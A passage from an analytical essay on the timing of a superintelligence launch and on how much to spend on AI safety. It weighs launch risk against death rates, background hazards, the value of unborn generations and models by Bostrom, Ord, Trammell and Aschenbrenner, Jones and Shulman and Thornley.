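The case for haste on behalf of remote generations depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular event. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and launching superintelligence is a step risk.

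McAleese takes most of his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with natural pandemics, these risks total about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, about 300 times that annual risk. If state risks were the only other danger, he writes, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

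New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is a little under 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% background hazard in the example.

The survival rule gives very different delays depending on which dangers it includes. All the delays below assume a 50% launch risk today. The lowest hazard comes from research by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites for an upper limit on natural extinction risk.

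| Background hazard | Delay with 10% yearly safety progress | Delay with 1% yearly safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year (natural causes) | 102 years | 834 years |
| 0.003% a year (all state risks) | 71 years | 510 years |
| 0.1% a year (new technologies included) | 38 years | 170 years |
| 1% a year | 17 years | 3 months |

The table shows that concern for the remote future can favour an early launch only if safety progress is slow and the risk from other dangers is around 1% a year, about ten times what Ord's figures imply. The delay of 834 years shouldn't be taken literally, since safety progress won't stay constant for that long and governments won't keep an agreement for centuries.

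McAleese's own guess, which differs from the table's assumption, is that the risk will fall steadily by about one percentage point a year, so a risk of 50% would take about 50 years to remove. If so, each year of waiting brings the same gain, and waiting stays worthwhile until the risk is almost gone, provided the background hazard is below 1%. He calls the estimate very uncertain.

The best argument for speed is about the order in which technologies arrive, and averaging the other dangers over a century hides it. If superintelligence comes first, it might prevent the first engineered plague, and humanity would face one great danger instead of several. Suppose that other technologies will soon bring an 8% risk of extinction, that an aligned superintelligence would remove it, and that launching now carries a 20% risk. Launching first gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. If humanity launches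 afterwards, it must survive both the 8% risk and the launch, so waiting is better only if the launch risk has fallen below 13%. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, that takes about four years. If the plague is only two years away and researchers can do little more to reduce the launch risk after it, humanity should launch first.

McAleese thinks the main weakness of this strategy is the safety work it gives up. The strategy is a poor trade when the launch risk is high. He put the risk from a superintelligence created in 2022 at around 50%, and accepting that risk to avoid an 8% risk would make extinction far more likely. He would rather slow AI and other dangerous technologies together while speeding up defences, but he doubts that governments could coordinate well enough.

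### Whether faster growth makes the future safer

High background risk is a problem for longtermists too. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year for ever, it can expect to last only about a century, and preventing one catastrophe saves about a century of history rather than millions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a summary of the paper, a large continuing risk greatly reduces the value of the future, and reducing risk today is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity can later eliminate most of the danger. Longtermists who think the present is very dangerous usually reply that it is a temporary "time of perils". Thorstad complains that they have mostly asserted this without a strong defence.

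Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to think the danger may be temporary, though their argument favours faster growth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Danger may therefore rise while a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to pay for much protection, and then fall as the society gets richer.

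If danger depends on the technology a society already has, faster growth lowers the total risk, just as a soldier crossing a street under sniper fire is safer the faster he runs, however good the sniper. In the model, the probability of surviving to a distant date is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard at every moment until then. Growing twice as fast halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves each level's contribution to X. In one simulation, humanity's chance of survival from today is 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

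Aschenbrenner argued in an earlier draft that stagnation was the dangerous choice. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding through the dangerous period might not help if the peak of risk was high enough. In the later model, the height of the peak makes no difference, because a higher peak also strengthens the case for passing through it quickly.

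The commenter was nevertheless right to worry about AI, because launching it is more like crossing a minefield. Each step is dangerous, and running does not reduce the number of steps the soldier must take. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as a separate case. If developing new technology twice as fast exactly doubles the hazard but halves its duration, the total risk is unchanged. If it more than doubles the hazard, perhaps because developers have no time to learn from one system before building the next, the total rises. Good policy can make speed the safer choice when one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. It helps much less when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They conclude that the effect of speed on total risk is ambiguous.

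A more direct problem with applying their result to AI is that it assumes everything speeds up together. They give an example in which it doesn't, where the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves only with calendar time. If technology grows slowly enough, humanity has a chance of surviving forever, but if it grows faster while the safety factor improves at the same pace as before, extinction becomes certain. People who want to delay AI think it is such a case, because faster development leaves too little time for safety research.

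Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against slowing the whole economy to make humanity safer. They accept that targeted restrictions on dangerous technologies may be worthwhile, and their case for growth relies on governments eventually regulating such technologies severely. In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which a government could accept while still delaying one launch.

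Even the ordinary case for progress becomes uncertain if humanity will eventually end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of the world's value over time. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he imagines moving all progress forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps when the sun burns out, it skips one year at today's standard of living and gains one at the much higher standard of the final year. If progress itself causes the end, say through a weapon that everyone can eventually build, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's standard without gaining one later.

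The loss Bostrom attributes to delay applies when humanity's end date is fixed, since the stars burn down whether or not anyone uses them. If launching AI would kill everyone whether it happened in 2035 or 2036, the end date depends on the launch date, and hurrying only deprives humanity of a year. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he leaves open whether progress as a whole is good. He does point out that natural extinction risk is too small for progress to reduce it by much, while progress seems to be creating larger risks.

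### Foreseeing effects on the remote future

Some advocates of faster AI reject this reasoning because they doubt that anyone can foresee effects that far ahead. Even specialists with decades of good data disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years. Nobody would agree to a ruinous war because a calculation showed that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. These advocates think that people should judge AI policy, like other policies, by its effects over the next few decades, and that the deaths better medicine could prevent are among the most foreseeable of those effects.

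Longtermists can reply that the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events because extinction is permanent. Nobody can predict how people will live in the year 5000, but there will be no people then if everyone dies in 2035. The longtermist argument therefore depends on a short-term prediction about whether a delay would make extinction at launch less likely. Arguments for speed on behalf of people alive today depend on the same kind of prediction.

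The reply works only if delay prevents the catastrophe and doesn't just postpone it. If AI would take control in 2055 instead of 2035 however carefully people prepared, twenty years of delay would matter a great deal to people now alive but hardly at all to people living in the year 5000. Some of the risk can be unavoidable without weakening the case much, provided that extra time reduces a substantial part of it. Suppose the launch risk is 50%, of which 20 points can never be removed, and safety work cuts the other 30 points by a tenth of what remains each year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delay is still 35 years, compared with 38 if the whole risk could be removed.

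Longtermists also hope to influence what kind of civilisation survives, for instance by shaping the values of the first superintelligent systems. The objection has more force here, because such an effect has to persist through many later changes, and a change in values, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

### AI successors

The same advocates also object that AI might replace humanity without ending civilisation. A large enough asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, and they might build their own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. This would be as bad as any other extinction for the eight billion people killed, but it might not destroy the astronomical value that makes extinction so important to longtermists.

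Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, not only humans. This would include thriving AI successors, so whether their takeover was an existential catastrophe under this definition would depend on what they did with the future.

Longtermists answer that the successors might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. The objectors see no reason why only biological brains should produce experience. But even conscious successors could be miserable, or could use most of the galaxy for purposes that neither they nor anyone else would find worthwhile.

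The survival model can show how much depends on this. Let v be the expected value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of one in which humanity keeps control. A catastrophe at launch now loses only 1 − v of the future, and the launch threshold rises to

p* = d / ((1 − v)(d + r))

With a 50% starting risk, 10% progress and a background hazard of 0.1%, the best delay falls from 38 years to 31 if v is 0.5, and to about 16 if v is 0.9. It reaches zero only when v is above about 0.98. On these figures, someone would need to be nearly certain that the successors' future would be as good as humanity's to favour an immediate launch. A one-in-ten chance that it would be worthless, with equal value otherwise, makes v 0.9 and would justify waiting about 16 years.

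The successors' future might also be better than humanity's, with more minds leading happier lives. Someone who expected that could set v at 1 or higher and would have no reason to delay for the sake of the remote future. The remaining objection to such a takeover would be that it killed everyone now alive and kept them from having the children and grandchildren they hoped for.

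## Children and grandchildren

Many people who worry about the future think mainly of their own children and grandchildren. Some of those grandchildren are at school, and others have not yet been conceived.

### Grandchildren already born

A person's launch threshold depends on her chance of dying in the coming year, so it changes greatly with age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives that chance for each year of age. The table of thresholds uses these figures in Bostrom's formula, in place of his average of 2.5%, and assumes 10% yearly safety progress. The thresholds are for someone who cares only about how long she herself will live. The last column shows her best wait if a launch today carries a 50% risk, taking into account that her chance of dying rises as she ages.

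| Age today | Chance of dying within a year | Launch threshold today | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | below zero | 32 years |
| 20 | 0.07% | zero | 28 years |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 19 years |
| 60 | 0.9% | 7% | 11 years |
| 70 | 1.8% | 14% | 7 years |
| 80 | 4.6% | 30% | 3 years |
| 90 | 13.8% | 56% | launch now |

Americans reach a 5% yearly chance of dying at about age 81. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* puts that age at 79 for men and 82 for women. With a 5% yearly chance of dying, the threshold is (0.05 − 0.0007) / (0.05 + 0.1054), or about 32%. Bostrom's average person has a 2.5% chance of dying this year, the same as an American aged 74.

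A ten-year-old has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Bostrom assumes a risk seven times higher for everyone after a successful launch, which implies that even a successful launch would make the child less safe. That implication is unrealistic, since medicine able to stop ageing would hardly make childhood more dangerous, but it barely affects the result. Even if a launch removed every risk of death, the child's threshold today would be only about 0.1%, because her risk is already so low.

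She should still want a launch eventually, because she too will grow old. The best launch date for her is when she is 42 and the launch risk has fallen to about 1.7%. She has a 97% chance of living that long, but fewer than one in 25 of today's 80-year-olds will even reach 100.

These are American death rates for 2024. In countries where people die younger, the thresholds are higher at most ages and the best waits are shorter. Ordinary medical progress would have the opposite effect.

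So far only the length of life has counted. With quality of life included, Bostrom's formula can be written as

p* = (m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after launch and ρ is the discount rate. If life after launch is twice as good and nobody discounts the future, the ten-year-old's best wait falls only from 32 years to 31. She can expect more than a thousand years of the better life whenever it starts, so starting a year later costs her little.

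Impatience makes a much bigger difference. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the child's threshold today rises from below zero to 11%, and her best wait falls to 14 years. The 80-year-old's threshold rises only from 30% to 33%, and the best wait shortens by about six months. The gap between the child's and the 80-year-old's preferred dates shrinks from 29 years to less than 12.

It is doubtful whether anyone should discount a child's future at 3% a year. At that rate, a year of her life at 70 counts for about a sixth of a year now. An adult may discount his own future that steeply, but a parent who did so when planning for a daughter's old age would seem careless.

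### When the old and the young care about each other

An old man who would launch soon for his own sake may prefer to wait for the sake of his grandchildren. Bostrom accepts this but points out that the young also love their parents and grandparents, and may want an earlier launch for their sake. He therefore suggests that concern for family might be "roughly a wash".

The thresholds by age make it possible to test this. Take an 80-year-old grandfather and his ten-year-old granddaughter, with a 50% risk today and 10% yearly progress. Each can expect the following years of life:

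| Launch date | Grandfather | Granddaughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| In 3 years | 760 | 890 | 1,650 |
| In 6 years | 710 | 1,030 | 1,740 |
| In 32 years | 9 | 1,360 | 1,370 |

The total is highest if the launch happens in six or seven years. That is much closer to his preferred date than to hers, because he would lose almost everything by waiting for her best date, while she would lose about a third of her expected years if the launch happened on his.

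If two people each care about the other's life as much as their own, both will want the date with the highest total for their two lives. If each cares half as much, the total still peaks in the same year, because their affection adds the same weight to both lives. Bostrom is therefore right that, for anyone who adds up the interests of the whole population, mutual affection of equal strength does not change the best date.

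If each gives the other's life half the weight of their own, the grandfather's preferred wait rises from three years to about five, while the granddaughter's falls from 32 years to about nine. Affection between them therefore shortens her preferred wait more than it lengthens his. But her affection has to be fairly strong to have this effect. If she gives his life less than about two fifths of the weight she gives her own, she does best to wait the full 32 years, by which time he will almost certainly have died.

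Love between generations may be unequal, since people usually expect grandparents to sacrifice more for grandchildren than the reverse. But even if a grandfather values his granddaughter's life as much as his own and she cares only about herself, adding up their preferences delays the launch only to about nine years from now, instead of six or seven.

Bostrom considers friends as well as family, and finds that concern for friends does not clearly favour either delay or speed. The very old have outlived many of their friends, and the very young have not yet made many. He does find that giving priority to the worse off slightly favours delay, an effect he calls subtle. Old people are worse off in that they have less time left, so their wishes get extra weight, and some of those wishes are for younger people.

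The cancelling argument is weak because it treats her death at ten and his at 80 as equal losses, on the grounds that either of them could have lived another 1,400 years. A launch on his preferred date has a 36% chance of killing her at 13. By ordinary life expectancy, a failed launch would then take about 66 years from her and fewer than eight from him. If he most wants her to grow up, he has a strong reason to wait. Her love for him gives her no matching reason to hurry, since he has already reached old age. Concern for kin cancels out only for people who value the extra centuries roughly in proportion to their length.

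### Grandchildren not yet conceived

An unborn grandchild does not love anyone yet, so she has no wish for an earlier launch to save her grandparents. That means no opposing wish offsets their concern for her. Whether their concern favours delay depends on how she counts morally, and there are three main possibilities.

On the strict person-affecting view, a child not yet born does not count, so people should choose the launch date as if no more children would ever be born. This leaves the thresholds unchanged.

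The strict view becomes awkward as time passes, because its answer can change as new people are born and begin to count. At today's birth rate, a ten-year delay would add more than 1.3 billion people. Today's ten-year-old wants to launch in 32 years, but by then there will be new ten-year-olds who, by the same calculation, will want to wait another 17 years.

Bostrom writes that if the people with influence over the launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may favour waiting for decades, after which their successors may have their own reasons to wait. He thinks rivalry between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is less confident about a world with one dominant developer or an international body in control.

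A second possibility is that an unborn grandchild counts if she will exist, but that never existing is no loss to her. Suppose a couple will have a daughter in 2040 unless everyone dies first. If an AI launch in 2035 succeeds, she is born into a world with excellent medicine. If it fails, she is never born, which on this view is not bad for her. A launch in 2045 could kill her at age five. The earlier date is therefore better for her, even if the risk of everyone dying is 30% in 2035 and only 10% in 2045.

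This treatment therefore favours speed. People born after a successful launch may benefit if it comes earlier, because technology will have had longer to improve, while a failed launch before their birth takes nothing from them. Suppose each year of delay reduces the benefit to future people by the equivalent of 1% of all the life that those now alive could gain from a successful launch. With Bostrom's death rate and 10% progress, the threshold then rises from 18.6% to about 24%, and the wait when the risk starts at 50% shortens from 9.4 years to just under seven.

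"She" has to mean whichever daughter the couple have, because a different launch date would usually lead to a different girl. If the comparison must involve the same individual in both cases, there are very few individuals to compare, and this treatment differs little from the strict view.

It also implies that the more grandparents care about giving future descendants a good life, the more risk they should accept that those descendants will never be born, which most grandparents would find perverse.

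The argument can instead favor waiting for a safer launch if AI takes control but leaves people alive, because the couple's daughter would then be born anyway, and a safer launch could have given her a better life. Someone who holds this view should be more willing to hurry when the danger is extinction than when it is a lasting loss of control.

The third possibility is that existing is itself a good for the grandchild, so a failed launch deprives the world of her whole life. This is the impersonal view, applied here only to the next few generations. It favours delay, because extinction now would prevent future lives as well as end present ones, whereas the grandchild can still be born after a few more years of waiting, even if her grandfather dies in the meantime.

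### Giving the unborn a weight

People who accept the third treatment don't have to count an unborn person as much as a living one. Someone may think it far more urgent to save a drowning child than to conceive another, yet still think the loss of all future children would be very bad. A small extension of Bostrom's timing model can represent such intermediate positions, though his paper doesn't include this extension.

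Let K be the weighted value of unborn generations relative to the post-launch lives of the living. If K is 1, the unborn matter as much, all together, as everyone now alive. A failed launch then destroys 1 + K units of value instead of one, so another year of safety work gains r × p × (1 + K). The losses from waiting remain the same, because only living people die while they wait. The rule for launching now becomes

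p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r(1 + K))

The model assumes that catastrophe means extinction and that delay costs the unborn nothing. With 10% yearly progress, it gives these results:

| K | Threshold at a 2.5% death rate | Threshold at a 0.76% death rate | Best wait from a 50% risk, at the 2.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 6.1% | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 17 years |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 39 years |
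| 100 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 67 years |

Doubling the value at stake in a launch roughly halves the acceptable risk. The waits before launch are longer than today's risk thresholds alone would imply, because people now alive die during the delay while the value of the unborn stays the same. After 28 years at a 2.5% annual death rate, half of the people now alive would be dead, and the unborn would count for twice as much relative to the survivors.

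K depends on how many generations someone includes. A century of births would add 13 billion people, or 1.6 for each person now alive. If each counted as much as a living person and could also expect 1,400 years of life, K would be 1.6, the threshold would be about 8%, and the wait starting from a 50% risk would be about 20 years. If each counted only a tenth as much, K would be 0.16 and the threshold would be 16.5%, not far below the figure for the living alone.

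These estimates are generous because births will probably decline. Nobody knows how many children people would have if they stopped ageing. If people kept having children at today's rate and hardly anyone died, the world's population would pass 20 billion within a century.

Near generations alone cannot bring K to 10 unless an unborn person counts several times as much as a living one. If the population stayed at the level the United Nations expects at the end of this century, and every year of life counted equally, humanity would have to last about 12,000 years for K to reach 10 and more than 100,000 years for it to reach 100. Someone who says she wants the launch risk below a quarter of a percent for her grandchildren's sake is probably also giving weight to far more distant descendants.

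K can also stand for something that matters to living people. A grandmother may want her family to continue after her death. That wish can still come true if she dies during a delay, but not if a failed launch kills everyone. So she could give K a positive value even if she thinks only living people count, provided that her wishes matter as well as her years of life. A childless man's hope for a family is different, because he may die during the delay before it is fulfilled.

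Neither of the model's two assumptions is quite right. If a catastrophe left people alive but halved the value of present and future lives, all the thresholds would double. The threat of a takeover that spared everyone and let them raise families might therefore justify much less delay than the threat of extinction.

The assumption that the unborn lose nothing from delay matters most when K is large. Suppose some other disaster has a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity before launch. At a 2.5% death rate, the threshold hardly changes for K = 1, but it rises from 2.1% to about 3% for K = 10 and from 0.2% to about 1.2% for K = 100. As K grows without limit, the rule becomes the longtermist one, in which the background extinction hazard sets the threshold.

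Long delays also harm people born during the wait. Over 67 years, billions of children would be born, and some of them would die of diseases that AI might have cured if it had been launched sooner. The two longest waits in the table are therefore too long even if the weights are right. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in his models, and that advice applies at least as much to this extension.

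### How much weight makes waiting worthwhile

Turning the formula round gives the smallest value of K that makes waiting better than launching now:

K = ((m₀ − m₁)/p₀ − m₀)/r − 1

where p₀ is the risk of launching today. A negative answer means that waiting is already worthwhile for the living alone.

| Risk today | Yearly safety progress | K needed at a 2.5% death rate | K needed at a 0.76% death rate |
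|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 | none |
| 5% | 10% | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 10% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.3 | none |
| 20% | 1% | 8.6 | 1.7 |

With Bostrom's death rate, a 10% risk and 10% progress, people should launch at once if only the living count. A K of 1.1 is enough to change that, which means counting each of 13 billion future people as about two thirds of a living person. At a 5% risk, K would have to be 3.4, more than twice what it would be if everyone born over a century counted as much as a living person.

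At today's death rate, the unborn need much less weight to justify waiting. With 10% progress, the interests of living people alone justify waiting at a 10% risk. At a 5% risk they do not, but waiting becomes justified if each unborn person counts about a seventh as much as a living one. Many people who care about having grandchildren at all would probably give the unborn that much weight. However, barely passing the threshold justifies only a short wait. A delay of decades requires either a much higher starting risk or much more weight on the unborn.

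Waiting is harder to justify when safety progress is slow. If the risk is 20% and falls by only 1% of its current level each year, K has to be about 1.7, even at the actual death rate. Giving every child born in the next century full and equal weight would leave the decision almost exactly balanced. If the risk is 5% and progress is equally slow, K has to be about 12, and concern for children and grandchildren could not justify waiting unless it extended to descendants thousands of years away.

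## Whether near generations alone justify giving AI catastrophe priority

Besides waiting, a government can make AI safer by paying for safety research, testing and inspection. People now alive then give up income instead of years of life. How much they should pay, and whether AI should come before other causes, depends on how large the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

### Covid and the price of a life

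In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI will pose at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that comparable spending on AI safety could be worthwhile. He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. An earlier model that he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether.

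His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. American agencies put it at about 10 million dollars. At that value, for example, 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which on average would kill one of them. The figure doesn't imply that anyone would sell their life for that price.

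At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about 85,000 dollars). If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread that sum over the intervening years by paying roughly 5% to 10% of their income each year. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it.

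### Jones's model

In the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. The risk, δ(x), falls as x rises. It comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and whoever survives enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption:

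u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this to find s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in multiples of a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side comes to 1.8%, so Jones suggests spending at least that share of GDP.

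For his main estimate, he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time and that money could remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. That share falls to 5.9% if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the risk starts at 2%.

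None of this counts future people. Jones adds them by increasing the value of survival. He tries one future generation as large as the present population and values a newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, who is about 40. This raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that vary the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger arrives:

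| Who counts, and the range of risk | Average share of GDP | Simulations that recommend nothing | Simulations that recommend at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living, 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The living and one future generation, 0–2% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| The living, 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the model, the best choice is to spend nothing when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In most simulations, though, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify spending at least 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts this at more than 310 billion dollars a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending about a third of that, 100 billion dollars a year, "straightforward to justify".

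### Ten years of income and one year of consumption

The recommended shares look too high given the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person nearly 1.6 years of income. In return, their risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.6 years of consumption.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life in multiples of one year's consumption, which makes each life count for ten times too much. The simple calculation that gave 1.8% has the same problem, and would give about 0.18% if spending and the value of a life were both measured against ten years. The Covid comparison and the figure of $100,000 per person are unaffected because they don't depend on the model.

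With both quantities on a ten-year basis and Jones's other main assumptions unchanged, the model recommends these shares of GDP:

| Risk of extinction | Only the living count | One future generation also counts | A century of births also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% | 26% |
| 10% | 16% | 30% | 33% |

The last column assumes 1.6 future people for each living person, which is the worldwide ratio for a century of births at today's rate.

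The case for heavy spending therefore needs a higher risk than Jones assumes. If only the living count, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and the best amount to spend would be zero in most of his simulations with risks of up to 2%. Counting one future generation lowers that threshold to about 0.6%. At a risk of 1%, spending is worthwhile in the model only if near generations count, whereas at 5% it is worthwhile either way and counting them changes only the amount.

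Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts 5% as the risk for the next decade should favour spending far more than 1% of GDP to reduce it, even if only people alive today count. But the survey's questions were not limited to a decade, and they covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

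The result for a 1% risk also depends on Jones's low estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk. Spending 100 billion dollars a year for ten years would cost about 3,000 dollars per American. At 10 million dollars a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. On his main assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But he assumes that the first dollars remove risk at nearly the same rate as later ones, whereas a government would presumably fund the cheapest and most useful projects first. Spending 100 billion dollars a year may therefore be justified even for a 1% risk, if there are enough good projects to fund.

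### Objections to the inputs

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper as "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he points out that Covid was clearly killing individual people and the cost of responding was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. Yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing or limiting climate change, which could mean that 1% for AI is too much or that the country spends too little on the climate.

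He is also wary of the researchers' estimates of risk. People handle small probabilities badly, and their answers depend on how a question is worded. Lashkari quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction funded and framed the survey. If the true risk is 0.5% or 1%, a tenth of the median answer, the best level of spending in the corrected model is zero when only people alive today are counted.

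Nobody can give these probabilities with confidence. Lashkari raises the possibility that society should be averse to ambiguity, and so choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. This rule favours spending more if people mainly doubt how large the risk is, but it may favour spending nothing if they mainly doubt whether safety research works, because in the worst case the money is wasted. He adds that evidence about the danger will arrive as the technology develops, while Jones's model allows only one decision for the whole period. A government could instead start with a modest programme and expand it if the evidence of danger grew.

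Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's central conclusion hard to dispute but observes that he doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests extending the model to national governments, each acting for its own citizens. But a safer AI system protects everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay. AI companies face a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather stay in the race than slow down alone, partly because it may believe it is safer than its rivals.

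### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide on road safety and pollution rules. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together.

They take their risk estimates from Ord: 10% over the next century for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

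This calculation probably overstates the risk of death. It treats Ord's 10% as entirely lethal, but his figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the danger from AI and pandemics may come mostly after the next decade, although they expect the world to be better prepared by then.

Their proposals include better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring sewage for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume these measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years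 reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, would go to Americans already alive. The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting unborn Americans or anyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest part of the argument. They defend it by imagining a thousand versions of the world, all consistent with present evidence, and asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This makes the assumption seem modest without giving evidence that the programme would work. The total also doesn't show how much AI safety should receive, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most 10 billion dollars to AI safety and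 governance. By the same cautious method, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0016 points, or one chance in 65,000.

### Why governments should not rely on longtermism

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they advise against using it to justify government policy. Many citizens don't agree that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. For those who do agree, the argument is too demanding, because it can justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in risk.

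In Jones's model, with consistent units and a 1% risk, the optimal spending to reduce the risk is zero if only living people count and 9% of GDP if people born over the next century count too. If there are a thousand future people for each living person, it is about 68%. No elected government could take two thirds of national income for this purpose and stay in office.

They argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction are often good ways to save people now alive, so a government using that analysis would fund them anyway. Further spending would achieve less, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total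 risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would cut the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

Some measures, such as well-stocked refuges, would save hardly anyone now alive but might help remote generations by letting a few survivors rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

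Unborn grandchildren can be counted in the same way, through what living people would pay to ensure that their families continue. Surveys would have to measure how much that is. Counting only what living people would pay limits the weight given to the distant future, but it also ignores descendants whom nobody alive cares about.

### Comparing AI safety with a malaria charity

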